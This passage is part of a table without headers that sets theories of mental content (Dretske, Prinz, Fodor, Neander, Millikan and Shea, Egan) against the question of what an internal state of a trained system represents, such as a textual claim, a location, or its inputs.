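| Several routes (Dretske) | different inputs with a common source, and a list of inputs that can grow | the claim, however worded; the location becomes a candidate if F also responds to independent clues | the location is a stronger candidate, but the set of all inputs remains a rival |
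| Training period (Dretske, 1981) | a state that indicates something perfectly during learning | the usual claim | undecided if Quillby is left out |
| Incipient cause (Prinz) | a cause that forms the state and covaries with it | no single first cause; texts fit best | still no single first cause |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | present laws, one of which supports the rest | the set of token patterns, if anything | the set of inputs, while the weights stay fixed |
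| Response functions (Neander) | selection for responding to a cause | the claim in the text | the location, if it is among F's causes |
| Use and success (Millikan, Shea) | selection or learning, and a task at which the state helps | the usual claim, or the writer's belief if F follows each writer | the location |
| Deployment functions | people who use the system for something | depends on the use; the location for a system that answers factual questions | the location, if people use it for deliveries |
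| Pragmatic views (Egan) | a purpose for the explanation | whichever label serves the purpose | whichever label serves the purpose |
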